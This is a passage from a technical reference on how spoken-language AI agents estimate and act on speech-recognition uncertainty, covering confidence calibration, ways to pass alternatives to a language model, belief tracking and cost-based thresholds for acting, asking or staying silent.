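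These scores are hard to automate. Singh and colleagues compared human ratings of 242 shop and phone company conversations with ratings by GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. For the phone company, human scores for irreversible actions were four to six times as high as the AI judges'. For recovery from recognition errors, the AI judges' scores were roughly four to nine times as high as the human scores. Human and AI ratings agreed much more closely on when the agent needed to confirm something.

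The human ratings aren't a reliable standard for every measure, either. In one group of shop conversations, three annotators gave average scores of 0.20, 0.65 and 0.26 for achieving the goal after a recognition error. Counting irreversible actions in the software's log would avoid some of this disagreement, but the log can't show whether the user agreed to those actions. In the Portland case, Alexa's log would show a request for confirmation followed by "right", so the message would count as confirmed. A tester would have to listen to the recording to discover that the couple weren't talking to Alexa.

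## Confidence scores and passing uncertainty to the agent

A cascade usually discards the recognizer's probabilities before the language model chooses an action. In the Oak Street request, the recognizer might have given "fifteen" 55% and "fifty" 45%. An agent with those figures could ask the user to confirm the number before placing the order, if the figures were accurate and the language model could use them correctly.

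### Where a confidence score comes from

Recognizers like Whisper write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculate a probability for each one. The simplest confidence score for a word combines the probabilities of its tokens. If a recognizer writes "fif" with a probability of 0.95 and then "teen" with 0.58, multiplying the probabilities gives 0.55 and taking the lower one gives 0.58. Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025) found in *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation* that taking the lowest probability worked better than multiplying or averaging.

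These scores are often too high. A large neural network can keep reducing its training loss by pushing probabilities toward 100%, even after it has stopped getting more words right. Each token's probability also assumes that the earlier tokens are correct, so after writing "diamond", a recognizer may give "sword" a high probability whatever the speaker said.

Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, ran nine recognizers on 90 English recordings. SpeechText.AI's average confidence was 98%, though its word error rate was 13%. IBM's recognizer made slightly more errors, at 15%, but its average confidence was a more realistic 87%. (Part of each error rate comes from missing words, which have no score.)

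### Measuring and improving calibration

A recognizer is well calibrated if about 80% of the words it scores at 80% are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the words or tokens into groups by score, then compare each group's average score with the share that were right:

ECE = sum over all groups of (words in group / all words) × |share right − average score|

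Suppose 900 words have an average score of 95% and 92% of them are right, while 100 words have an average score of 55% and 35% of them are right. The ECE is only 0.047 (0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.20), even though the scores an agent most needs, those of the doubtful words, are on average 20 points too high.

Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, added noise to 400 recorded sentences and transcribed them with an English version of Whisper. Accuracy fell quickly once the noise was louder than the speech. Calibration stayed fairly stable, with confidence scores mostly falling along with accuracy, until the noise had roughly three to ten times the power of the speech. In the heaviest noise, 10% to 20% of tokens were wrong but had scores of at least 70%. Huo and colleagues excluded obvious cases of invented text, such as "Thank you for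 watching", from their results.

Temperature scaling, a common way to correct overconfidence, divides the model's raw scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. With T = 2, a 90/10 split between two words becomes 75/25. The candidates stay in the same order, so the transcript doesn't change. Huo and colleagues applied this only to tokens that a small classifier had flagged as probably overconfident. In heavy noise, it reduced the ECE from 0.086 to 0.036 and the share of confident errors from 11.1% to 6.6%.

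But the adjusted scores were hardly any better at separating right tokens from wrong ones. At the cutoff where the two error rates are equal, 28.8% of wrong tokens passed and the same share of right tokens failed before the correction. Afterward, both figures were 27.8%. Well-calibrated scores can still be useless for finding errors. For example, a recognizer that gets 94% of words right and gives every word a score of 94% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which words are wrong.

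### How many errors the scores catch

Kuhn and colleagues tested how well the nine recognizers' confidence scores identified wrong words. Depending on the recognizer, 41% to 55% of the words flagged as doubtful were actually wrong, and the flags covered 36% to 64% of the errors. A real agent would do worse, because the researchers used the correct text to choose the best cutoff for each transcript, and an agent doesn't have that text. The average best cutoff was 0.55 for AssemblyAI and 0.94 for Google, so a developer who switches recognizers can't keep the old cutoff.

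Those figures exclude missing words. If a recognizer drops "at ten" from "turn off the heating at ten", the four remaining words may all have high scores.

A separate model can estimate confidence better than the recognizer's own probabilities do. Aggarwal and colleagues trained a copy of Whisper to take a recording and its transcript and output a score for each word. A randomly chosen correct word scored higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one 94.4% of the time, compared with 86.2% for Whisper's token probabilities. On noisy dinner-party recordings, the figures were 89.8% and 69.4%. The model also worked on another company's recognizer without retraining. But the best version is as large as the recognizer itself, so running it adds delay and cost to a live call.

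Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026), in *Ask, Don't Guess*, trained a scorer to predict which errors the recognizer would correct if it heard the words more clearly. They trained it by comparing transcripts of the same speech from distant and close microphones. The scorer also estimates how many words are missing. With the cutoff set so that 70% of flagged tokens were real errors, it found 32.5% of the errors in a set of meeting recordings and 49.4% in a set of dinner-party recordings. A simpler score, based on how widely the recognizer spread its probabilities, found 4.0% and 18.5%. The trained scorer had no advantage on a small collection with less than an hour of training speech, but a version trained on the larger dinner-party collection did better on that small collection.

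*Proactive for Uncertainty* (2026) argues that a confidence score doesn't distinguish between a word that the recognizer heard badly and one that the system failed to understand, so it uses separate detectors for the two problems. Together with clarifying questions, these detectors reduced the word error rate by 31%. They don't seem to transfer easily. When Parashar and colleagues adapted the detectors for hearing errors to live transcription of distant speech, the detectors found only 3.8% and 11.2% of the errors in the same two collections.

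### Confidence in a word, an argument and an action

A tool-call argument can be less certain than any of its parts. If a recognizer gives each character in a ten-character booking code a 98% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the whole code has only an 82% chance of being right (0.98¹⁰). An argument can also be more certain than the words it comes from. If a recognizer scores "15" and "fifteen" as equally likely, its confidence in each is low, but the number is the same either way. Wang and colleagues found that a wrong "the" seldom changes a tool call and a wrong "not" often does, so an average score for the whole sentence is a poor measure of the risk of a wrong call.

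Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* that confidence in an action depends on whether the person was talking to the agent and has the right to make the request, as well as on the words. The probability that the action is correct can't exceed that of the least certain condition. If the three conditions are independent, their probabilities multiply, so 95% confidence in each gives only 86% for the action. In the paper's version of the parcel order, the agent is 90% sure that the speech was meant for it, 85% sure that the speaker is the account holder and 55% sure of the house number, which gives 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.55, or about 42%.

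The formula leaves out the language model's own mistakes, which Wang and colleagues' agent made even with perfect transcripts.

In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had text agents report both their confidence in the next action and their doubt about whether the request was complete. In simulated household tasks, half of which lacked necessary details, agents reporting both numbers scored 73% higher than agents reporting a single confidence figure on a combined measure of asking when needed and not asking otherwise. But a request to send a package to "fifty Oak Street" is complete even if the address was mistranscribed, so an agent that has only the text could be confident on both counts and still use the wrong address.

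### Ways to pass on doubt

The parcel request might reach the language model in any of these forms. The percentages are made up.

| Form | What the language model receives |
|---|---|
| Marked word | send a package to fifteen (55% confident) Oak Street |
| N-best list | send a package to fifteen Oak Street (45%) <br> send a package to fifty Oak Street (40%) <br> send the package to fifteen Oak Street (10%) <br> send the package to fifty Oak Street (5%) |
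| Word confusion network | send (a 85% / the 15%) package to (fifteen 55% / fifty 45%) Oak Street |
| Several recognizers | two recognizers wrote "fifteen" and one wrote "fifty" |
| Listening again | the transcript and the recording of the number |

Marking a word as uncertain shows the agent where the transcript may be wrong, but not what the alternative was. That may be enough for the agent to ask a question, though marking words did little to help people in a study by Kuhn and colleagues, in which 36 participants corrected transcripts while listening to the recording. Participants removed 48% of the errors when the uncertain words were underlined and 47% when nothing was underlined.

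An n-best list includes the alternatives, and adding up the probabilities of the lines that lead to the same tool call gives the probability of the argument (45% + 10% = 55% for house number 15). But the list repeats the whole sentence for every combination of alternatives, so five uncertain positions with two options each would need 32 lines.

A word confusion network lists the alternative words at each position in an utterance. *Joint Contextual Modeling for ASR Correction and Language Understanding* (2020) describes these networks as much smaller than full lattices, with comparable or better accuracy. To show that a word may not have been spoken, a network needs an empty option, such as "do (not 60% / nothing 40%) book the flight". Without that option, the language model's input doesn't show that the "not" is in doubt.

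### What language models do with the alternatives

Parashar and colleagues gave Gemini 3.8 Flash, a recent language model, five candidate transcripts of each recording and ten worked examples, and asked it for the correct text. It removed 6% of the word errors in the meetings and 5% in the dinner parties. Always picking the best of the five candidates would have removed 28% and 27%, so the model achieved about a fifth of that reduction. The method could not fix most of the errors because even the best candidate contained them. The recordings were difficult, with word error rates of 30% and 64% before correction, and the method may work better on clearer speech.

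Confusion networks gave similarly small gains in an older experiment. In *Towards ASR Robust Spoken Language Understanding Through In-Context Learning*, Everson, Gu and colleagues (2024) gave the networks to GPT-3.5 and two much smaller models as plain text, with alternatives separated by a slash or a vertical bar. With one worked example, the share of spoken questions that GPT-3.5 answered exactly rose from 43.0% to 44.7%. Without an example, every version of the network did worse than the single transcript, and the worst reduced the share from 36.5% to 21.0%. On sorting airline requests by type, GPT-3.5 improved from 84.6% to 85.0%, while the smallest model fell from 66.8% to as low as 51.9%.

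The extra words can lead the model to a wrong answer even when the original transcript was right. The recognizer correctly transcribed one of Everson and colleagues' questions, "what do these teachers not do?", but the network replaced the ending with options such as "knocked" and "knock", and GPT-3.5 answered "knock". Their notation also dropped all empty options, so it couldn't show doubt about whether a word was there. Leaving out alternatives with a probability below 30% helped in the question-answering test, and that cutoff would have kept both "fifteen" and "fifty".

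The language models are now obsolete, but a better model wouldn't necessarily have recovered the "not", because it was lost through how the researchers built and filtered the network.

Neither experiment measured tool calls or let the model ask the speaker anything. Both therefore miss what is probably the list's main benefit for a voice agent, which is that it gives the agent a reason to ask and the options to offer. No language model can work out from the sentence alone whether the parcel is going to number 15 or number 50. If it has to choose, it should pick "fifteen" and will be wrong 45% of the time.

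### Combining several recognizers

A system can also detect uncertainty by running several recognizers and checking whether they agree. *RECOVER* (2026) corrects names using transcripts from different recognizers, or several from the same one. It can combine the transcripts by voting or let a language model choose among them, and it limits corrections to a list of known names. In the parcel example, a list of the customer's saved addresses would resolve the ambiguity if it included number 15 but not number 50.

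A simple vote treats all recognizers as equally reliable. Latif and colleagues propose that each one should return its answer, its confidence and an estimate of how well it works in the current conditions. The weight of its vote is the confidence multiplied by that estimate. Suppose one recognizer outputs "fifty" with 90% confidence but performs poorly on overlapping voices, so its estimate for this recording is 0.3. Another outputs "fifteen" with 80% confidence and an estimate of 0.9. "Fifty" would win on confidence alone, by 0.9 to 0.8, but "fifteen" wins by 0.72 to 0.27 once the estimates are included.

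A simulation tested this with three imaginary systems. One recognizer failed in noise, another failed when people talked over one another, and an audio model was moderately accurate throughout.

| Method | Right content | Wrong actions |
|---|---|---|
| Best single system | 78.4% | 3.9% |
| Majority vote | 81.2% | 3.1% |
| Weighted by confidence | 83.5% | 2.6% |
| Weighted by confidence and conditions | 88.9% | 1.7% |
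| Same, but ignoring overlapping voices | 85.6% | 2.3% |

The gain from 83.5% to 88.9% depends on a good estimate of the conditions, and more than half of it disappears when the estimate ignores overlapping voices. The simulation also assumes that the systems fail in different situations, which favors any method that can tell those situations apart, but real recognizers often fail on the same recordings. A vote would have helped little with the Emirati Arabic clips that were hard for every system in Mansoor and colleagues' tests. Latif and colleagues consider the result supported only in simulation.

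### Speech-native models and listening again

A speech-native model has no separate recognizer to supply confidence scores, so any estimate of uncertainty has to come from the model itself. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (Kuan, Huang and Lee, 2026) compares five methods of estimating it on three small open models that take in audio. Two methods use the probabilities of the tokens in the model's answers. Two sample ten answers to the same question and measure how much they differ in meaning. The last, P(True), gives the model its own answer and measures the probability it assigns to "true" rather than "false".

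For the parcel, a developer could sample the house number ten times. If the model answers 15 six times and 50 four times, the entropy, a standard measure of spread, is:

−(0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.4) = 0.97 bits

The maximum entropy for two options is 1 bit. If a model outputs "15" nine times and "50" once, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and if all ten outputs are identical, it is 0. But a model that consistently mistranscribes someone because of their accent may output the same wrong number ten times, and the entropy will also be 0.

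On general questions about audio, comparing meanings and P(True) usually identified wrong answers better than token probabilities did. On unanswerable questions and questions about sounds that weren't there, the best method varied with the model and the test. Those questions more closely resemble the case of a missing or inaudible number, so a developer can't assume one method will work best for a voice agent. Kuan and colleagues didn't test tool calls, and sampling ten answers could be too slow for a live conversation.

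Current agents have some ability to detect their own mistakes. In *τ-Elicitation*, the agents based on GPT and Gemini checked 66% and 64% of the details they had got wrong, compared with 50% of those they had got right. The difference is modest, and about a third of their errors went unchecked. Grok's agent checked nearly everything, whether right or wrong.

A cascade could also have a speech-native model check doubtful parts of a recording. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) gives examples of where this might and might not help. In noise, Whisper transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down", and the cascade chose the wrong action. A small speech-native model recovered the command from the audio. In another recording, it identified the general request but changed "rap" to "rock". These are selected examples, but they suggest that a second model may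 be more helpful for choosing the action than for capturing an exact value. Kuan and colleagues conclude that switching to slower reasoning when a model is uncertain helps only if the slower method is better. Similarly, a second speech model that also confuses "fifteen" with "fifty" would add delay without correcting the error.

### Belief tracking in earlier dialogue systems

Earlier dialogue systems had a method for carrying doubt from one turn to the next. In 2007, Jason Williams and Steve Young described a spoken dialogue as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model for choosing actions when the true situation is hidden. The hidden part is what the user wants. The system keeps a probability for each possible goal, known collectively as its belief, and updates them whenever the user speaks:

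new belief in a goal ∝ P(what the recognizer heard | goal) × old belief in the goal

The full version also allows the user's goal to change between turns. The system uses its belief to decide whether to act or ask, based on the expected reward of each. Xu and colleagues mention that some later systems fed word confusion networks into the calculation, so a recognizer's second choice could also count as evidence. In a 2013 review, Young and colleagues explain that realistic tasks have too many possible goals to track exactly. Designers therefore followed only the most probable goals or tracked separate parts of a goal, such as an address and a date, with simplified links between them.

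With the parcel, the system starts with a belief of 0.55 in "fifteen" and 0.45 in "fifty". It asks for the number again, and the recognizer hears "fifteen". Suppose the recognizer is right 90% of the time with either number and otherwise hears the other one:

- fifteen: 0.55 × 0.9 = 0.495
- fifty: 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045

Dividing each figure by their total, 0.54, gives a new belief of 0.92 in "fifteen". If the system asks once more and hears "fifteen" again, the belief rises to 0.99. If the first reply had been transcribed as "fifty", the belief in "fifteen" would have dropped to 0.12. How high the belief must be before the agent places the order depends on how serious a mistake would be.

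This calculation treats each reply as independent evidence, but they all come from the same voice, often through the same microphone and in the same noise. Suppose the recognizer transcribes this speaker's "fifty" as "fifteen" 60% of the time.

| Replies heard as "fifteen" | Belief if 10% of "fifty" replies are misheard | Belief if 60% are misheard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| One | 0.92 | 0.65 |
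| Two | 0.99 | 0.73 |

A system that relies on the average error rate would assign 99% confidence to an address that has only a 73% chance of being right. Large differences between voices are plausible. In *τ-Elicitation*, agents' success rates differed by 15 to 28 points between their best and worst caller voices, though only Gemini's results gave statistical evidence of a difference across the voices. None of the agents checked details more often for the voice it handled worst. Using a different kind of evidence, such as a saved address or a number typed on the keypad, avoids repeating the same mistake.

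Latif and colleagues argue that current audio agents have largely abandoned belief tracking. In a typical cascade, the conversation history contains the words "fifteen Oak Street" but not their confidence scores, so ten turns later the language model cannot detect that the number was transcribed with only 55% confidence.

### Telling the model to distrust the transcript

The simplest alternative is an instruction in the prompt, such as *EVA-Bench*'s warning about transcription errors. *EVA-Bench* doesn't compare results with and without the warning, so the warning's effect is unknown. Experiments on related problems suggest that such instructions help somewhat.

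One of those problems is speech meant for someone else. Latif and colleagues used recordings from smart glasses in which the wearer was talking to another person. The audio model Qwen2-Audio made a tool call in response to 41.2% of the recordings. Telling it to stay silent unless its user was addressing it reduced the rate to 27.3%, and having it reason about who was talking to whom reduced the rate to 19.4%. A separate decision step that used probability estimates lowered the rate to 7.9%, though it asked a question about a third of the time.

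In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) compared giving language models instructions alone with giving them instructions plus evidence of uncertainty. The models received written questions, many of them ambiguous, and could answer, ask for clarification or decline. In one version, the model also received ten of its own sampled answers.

| Model | Direct answer | Instructions only | Instructions and ten samples |
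|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 40.1% | 42.8% | 58.8–63.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1% | 67.4% | 68.4–69.8% |

The instructions alone did little for Qwen but produced most of Gemini's improvement, so a capable model may not need much more than a prompt. The scores exclude questions that a model declined, which accounts for much of Qwen's gain with the samples. The test also favors prompting because the ambiguity was in the written question, where the model could find it. If "fifteen" is transcribed as "fifty", nothing in the transcript shows that the speaker might have said "fifteen".

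Asking a language model to state its confidence as a percentage doesn't solve this. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters nearly always give a figure close to the maximum, whether they are right or wrong. Larger models may do better, but they still can't recover probabilities that the recognizer discarded.

A warning in the prompt is worth including because it takes almost no effort to add and can catch garbled text. Developers can make it more specific by telling the model to check every address, amount and email, because errors in these do the most damage. That rule works without confidence scores, but the agent will question a house number transcribed with 99% confidence just as often as one transcribed with 55%.

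## When an agent should act, ask or stay silent

An agent that is 55% confident of a house number needs a rule for what to do next. It could place the order, ask the user or do nothing. The best choice depends on both the confidence score and how serious a mistake would be.

### Fixed thresholds in earlier dialogue systems

Earlier dialogue systems usually compared the recognizer's confidence score with a few fixed thresholds. *Making grounding decisions* (Skantze, 2007) illustrates this scheme with an example in which a user has just mentioned a red building to a system that guides pedestrians through a city.

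| Confidence | What the system does | Example reply |
|---|---|---|
| High | Accepts the value | "OK, can you see a tree?" |
| Fairly high | Accepts it and repeats it (implicit confirmation) | "OK, a red building. Can you see a tree?" |
| Fairly low | Asks about it (explicit confirmation) | "A red building?" |
| Low | Rejects it | "What did you say?" |

Developers typically chose the thresholds by intuition. *Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces* (Bohus, 2007) gives the example of a commercial recognizer that rejected anything scoring below 45 out of 100. Its manual strongly advised developers not to change that number.

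Raising a confidence threshold makes the system reject more misheard values, but also more correct ones. The right threshold therefore depends on the action. One that works for switching on a lamp would let through too many errors in payments, while one strict enough for payments would make the agent question many requests about lamps. Some newer agents still use one threshold for every action. Matsnev's text agents, for example, ask for clarification whenever their uncertainty about a request reaches a fixed level, whatever the action would do.

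### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out the best threshold for a simple version of this problem in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, restate the rule for a program that sorts inputs into categories and may decline to answer. A wrong answer costs 1, declining costs c, and a right answer costs nothing. If the program's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing costs 1 − p on average. The program should therefore guess only when 1 − p is less than c:

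answer if p > 1 − c

With c = 0.2, the program answers when its estimated probability of being correct is above 80%. It answers at both 88% and 96%, so the estimate only has to be accurate near the threshold.

Chow's rule treats all wrong answers as equally bad and assumes the probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule's single threshold is no longer the best choice when the probabilities contain errors, and that separate thresholds for different categories can do better. This matters for voice agents because speech recognizers' confidence scores are often too high.

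### Measuring what mistakes cost

In *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty*, Paek and Horvitz (2000) replaced fixed thresholds with a calculation of expected utility. Their system, Quartet, could carry out a request, confirm it, ask the user to repeat it, wait, or ignore the speech. It estimated the probability of several situations, such as a recognition failure or a misunderstood goal. It then averaged the benefit of each response across those situations, weighted by probability, and chose the response with the highest average.

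One prototype worked as a receptionist at Microsoft. A visitor asked to see Fred Smith, and although the transcript ended in the nonsense phrase "way you contact in", the purpose was clear enough for the system to call Smith. When a longer request came out garbled, the system asked the visitor to repeat it. Another prototype changed presentation slides and used a camera to estimate whether the speaker was facing it. If the speaker turned to the audience, the system could ignore even clearly recognized words as overheard speech. Paek and Horvitz describe individual exchanges but don't report error rates, so the paper doesn't show how well the method worked overall.

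In *A principled approach for rejection threshold optimization in spoken dialog systems*, Bohus and Rudnicky (2005) estimated utilities from records of a system for booking conference rooms. According to Bohus's thesis, the records covered 449 dialogues with 46 people, in which the system had rejected everything with a confidence score below 0.3. A statistical model related the average number of right and wrong values per turn to whether the booking succeeded. Bohus then simulated different rejection thresholds for three types of question.

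| The system's question | Effect of a right value | Effect of a wrong value | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ("How may I help you?") | +0.58 | −0.37 | 0 |
| Yes or no | +3.39 | −0.62 | 0 |
| Another value, such as a start time | +2.53 | −3.56 | 0.61 |

(The effects are changes in the log odds of a successful booking.)

A threshold of 0 means the system should accept every answer. After open questions, the old threshold had made it reject 17.4% of utterances that it had understood correctly, mostly long ones. A wrong start time did far more damage, so the system needed more confidence before accepting a start time.

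Bohus's model predicts that the new thresholds would raise the success rate from 82.75% to 87.16%, but nobody tested them with users. For open and yes-or-no questions, the estimated harm from wrong values was also too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The method maximizes average success, so it gives no extra weight to a rare but serious mistake. Accepting every "yes" may be reasonable for a room booking, but in Portland a misheard "right" led Alexa to send a private recording.

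Skantze measured costs in syllables, because the length of the dialogue was the best predictor of user satisfaction. A misheard landmark can make the system lose track of where the user is, and finding the user again takes 97 syllables on average. A misheard destination adds about 262 syllables. Skantze's formulas and estimates give these thresholds for accepting a value without checking it:

| The user says | Confidence needed |
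|---|---|
| I can see a **two**-storey building | 71% |
| I can see a **mailbox** | 83% |
| I want to go to an **ATM** | 96% |

Many buildings have two storeys, so knowing that a building has two does little to narrow down the user's location, and a mistake about it does little harm. A mistake about the destination, the ATM, sends the user across the city. A single threshold of 83% would suit the mailbox but would be too strict for the building and too lenient for the ATM. Skantze hadn't yet tried these thresholds in a working system.

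### A threshold for each action

Latif and colleagues adapt Chow's rule to tool calls. Let p be the probability that an action is what the user wants. A right action gains G, a wrong one costs C, and a question costs the user κ (the Greek letter kappa) in time and effort. If the question always settles the matter, the average results are:

- act now: pG − (1 − p)C
- ask first: G − κ

Acting is at least as good as asking when pG − (1 − p)C ≥ G − κ. Moving the terms around gives (1 − p)(G + C) ≤ κ, and therefore:

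act if p ≥ 1 − κ / (G + C)

Only the ratios between the three values matter. Latif and colleagues use G = 1 and κ = 0.3, so asking a question reduces the value of a right action by 30%. If a wrong action does as much harm as a right one does good (C = 1), the threshold is 1 − 0.3/2, or 0.85. If it does ten times as much harm (C = 10), the threshold is 1 − 0.3/11, or about 0.97. An agent that is 90% confident should therefore read out the weather for its best guess at the city the user named, but it should ask before ordering a delivery.

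A rough estimate of C is often good enough. Halving C from 10 to 5 lowers the threshold to 0.95, and doubling it to 20 raises it to 0.99. It is harder to get a confidence score that reliably distinguishes 95% from 99%, and few recognizers provide one. For actions where a mistake would be serious, the agent should therefore usually ask every time.

### Questions that fail

The formula assumes that asking always removes the doubt, but the user may not answer, or the recognizer may transcribe the answer wrongly too. Skantze's system dropped a correct value if the user didn't confirm it, and kept a wrong value it had repeated back to the user if the user didn't object.

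Latif and colleagues cover the case in which a failed question ends in silence. Suppose a question works with probability q, and that doing nothing about a genuine request costs M. Asking is then worth qG − (1 − q)M − κ, and the rule becomes:

act if p ≥ 1 − ((1 − q)(G + M) + κ) / (G + C)

A failed question can also end in a wrong action. The rule for this case is this reference's own extension and isn't in Latif and colleagues' paper. Suppose the agent acts on whatever answer it gets, and let r be its chance of being right after asking. Asking is then worth rG − (1 − r)C − κ. Setting this against pG − (1 − p)C and dividing by G + C gives:

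act if p ≥ r − κ / (G + C)

The table uses G = 1 and κ = 0.3 again, with M = 0.5.

| What happens after the question | Threshold for C = 1 | Threshold for C = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The answer always settles the matter | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| The answer settles it 80% of the time, and otherwise the agent does nothing | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| The agent acts on the answer and is right 90% of the time | 0.75 | 0.87 |

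When an agent's questions are less reliable, it gains less by asking, so the threshold for acting falls in both versions. But the agent can also do nothing, at a loss of M. Acting is better than doing nothing only if p is at least (C − M) / (G + C), which is 0.86 when C = 10. The agent shouldn't make the call with C = 10 at lower confidence than that, however unreliable its questions are.

For the earlier speaker, whose "fifty" comes out as "fifteen" 60% of the time, the agent starts with 55% confidence in "fifteen" and would be right only about 68% of the time after asking for the number once more. The last formula gives a threshold of 0.65 for C = 10, so asking and then acting is better than acting immediately. Both are still worse than doing nothing. The agent should have the user type the number instead, or leave the order alone.

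### Why confidence in the words is not enough

In these formulas, p also depends on whether the user was talking to the agent and was entitled to give the command. If the agent is 95% confident of each of these and of the words, and the three are independent, p is only about 0.86. With the costs above, this p is high enough only for actions with a C of about 1.1 or less. Even a perfect recognizer would raise p only to 0.90, still well below the 0.97 needed for the delivery.

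Whether the agent should ask also depends on the probability that the speech was meant for it, because a question is pointless if nobody was talking to the agent. Latif and colleagues calculate that asking is better than staying silent only if this probability is above κ / (G + M), or 0.2 with these values. They recommend a higher threshold in practice, because interrupting a conversation between other people is socially disruptive.

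Current audio models often don't make this distinction on their own. *Do Audio LLMs Listen Before They Act?* (2026) introduced VGBench, a set of 1,018 test items that includes commands spoken by someone other than the user. Latif and colleagues cite its result for one model, which chose the right tool in 96% to 97% of ordinary cases but stayed silent only 1% of the time when the same command came from a different speaker.

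### Testing a separate decision layer

Latif and colleagues propose that the language model only suggest tool calls. A small separate program, the decision layer, holds each call and determines whether the agent should act, wait, ask or stay silent. It receives estimates of who was speaking, who the speech was for, how reliable the words are and whether the sentence is finished, along with the risk of the proposed action.

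The main version uses short rules that people can read and check. It stays silent if the speech was probably for someone else and waits if the user seems to be mid-sentence. If the speech was for the agent but confidence in the words is only moderate, it asks before a risky action and goes ahead with a harmless one. An optimization program uses example data to set what counts as low, moderate or high. Applying the rules takes less than 0.1 milliseconds, but estimating who the speech was for can take much longer.

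The main test used the smart-glasses recordings described earlier, again with Qwen2-Audio as the agent. There were 582 recordings of side talk (the wearer talking to someone else) and 500 of valid requests. Latif and colleagues set aside 30% of the recordings for tuning.

| System | Side talk that led to an action | Valid requests served, if every question works |
|---|---|---|
| Model acts directly | 41.2% | 88.4% |
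| Threshold on confidence in the words | 36.5% | 79.0% |
| Best prompt | 19.4% | 84.7% |
| Decision layer with tuned rules | 7.9% | 84.6% |
| Same, with a separate side-talk detector and several microphones | 4.1% | 86.2% |

A threshold on the words alone hardly helped, because the recognizer often transcribes side talk well. Several decision layers that also estimated who the speech was for reduced the rate of actions on side talk to between 7% and 10% while serving 83% to 85% of valid requests. Simple tuned thresholds did as well as more elaborate rules, so the information a layer receives matters more than how the layer combines it. When the same model used the transcript instead of the audio to judge who the speech was for, actions on side talk rose from 7.9% to 21.6%. A cascade that passes on only text would have this handicap.

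The service figures are less certain because the recordings contain no answers to the agent's questions. If 80% of questions succeed, the layer serves 79.0% of valid requests, nearly six points fewer than the best prompt. The layers prevented most wrong actions, but largely by interrupting people with questions, which they asked after 34% to 38% of side-talk recordings. Adjusting the rules to ask less often cut these interruptions to 17.9% but raised actions on side talk to 13.2%.

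The layer raised the rate of correct silence from 3.1% to 65.8% on VGBench's commands from a different speaker. That test uses synthetic voices, so it is weaker evidence about real conversations. A model trained for the task stayed silent 91.3% of the time. Latif and colleagues argue that such a model doesn't account for the risk of an action and has no option to ask. They suggest using its output as one of the layer's inputs.

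The results on valid requests are more relevant to mishearing. When Latif and colleagues removed the layer's information about risk and retuned it to ask as often as before, it carried out five times as many high-risk requests with the wrong content. Most of the extra mistakes were misrecognized names and numbers that the full layer would have asked about. This is the best evidence in the study that taking account of risk reduces the harm from transcription errors, though all three agents tested were open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

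Latif and colleagues also simulated 200,000 requests, 40% of them high-risk (C = 10) and the rest low-risk (C = 1). A threshold on the words alone led to wrong actions in 14.0% of cases. Adding evidence about who was speaking and who the speech was for reduced this to 1.4%. Layers that ignored risk got about 1.4% of high-risk actions wrong, while tuned layers that considered risk got at most 0.05% wrong. When the simulated recognizer was overconfident, the error rates were about 7% for layers that ignored risk and at most 0.3% for those that considered it.

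These differences are much larger than those on recorded audio, and they depend on invented error rates and confidence scores. They show what the method could achieve if those assumptions held, but they don't measure how often a real agent would make mistakes.

The best policy in the main simulation was to ask for confirmation before every high-risk action and also check who was speaking and to whom. The simulation had only two levels of risk, which favors this policy. Still, the policy helps developers because it doesn't require an accurate confidence score for the riskiest calls. Its drawback is that the agent asked a question in 65.6% of cases.

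### Who decides what a mistake costs

Paek and Horvitz suggest getting utilities from users by running experiments or asking them directly. Bohus and Skantze calculated them from what happened in earlier dialogues. Latif and colleagues used a fixed list that classed payments, messages and device control as high-risk and requests for information as low-risk.

Each approach can miss some of the harm an error does. Users can judge how annoying a wrong delivery would be, but may not think of rare accidents. Past dialogues contain few disasters from which to estimate a cost. A company that sets C itself may count the refund for a wrong parcel but not the customer's lost afternoon, and it has a direct interest in keeping calls short. Errors can also harm people who never use the agent, such as other drivers near a car that has just switched off its headlights.

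The developer of a tool is usually in the best position to say whether its effects can be undone. Latif and colleagues propose that tools report how reliable their results are, and that tools with outside effects also supply a score for risk and reversibility. They don't specify a format. A simple version for some made-up tools might look like this:

| Tool | Effect | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|
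| `get_weather` | None | Nothing to undo |
| `set_thermostat` | Changes a setting | Yes, at any time |
| `create_delivery` | Places a paid order | Until the driver collects the parcel |
| `send_message` | Reaches another person | No |

The agent's developer could turn these labels into values of C, and software outside the language model could block a risky call until the user confirms it. A single label for each function is sometimes too crude. Switching off a car's headlights is harmless in a garage but dangerous on a highway, and a $5,000 payment is riskier than a $5 one. The declared risk should therefore depend on the function, its arguments and the situation. It should also reflect more than whether the action can be reversed, because a driver can switch the headlights back on but can't undo a crash that happened while they were off.

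### The objection that people won't put up with the questions

An agent that checks everything is safe but tiresome, and people may stop using it. In an extreme case, Latif and colleagues had an optimization program maximize average utility alone, and the resulting agent never acted and asked a question 78% of the time.

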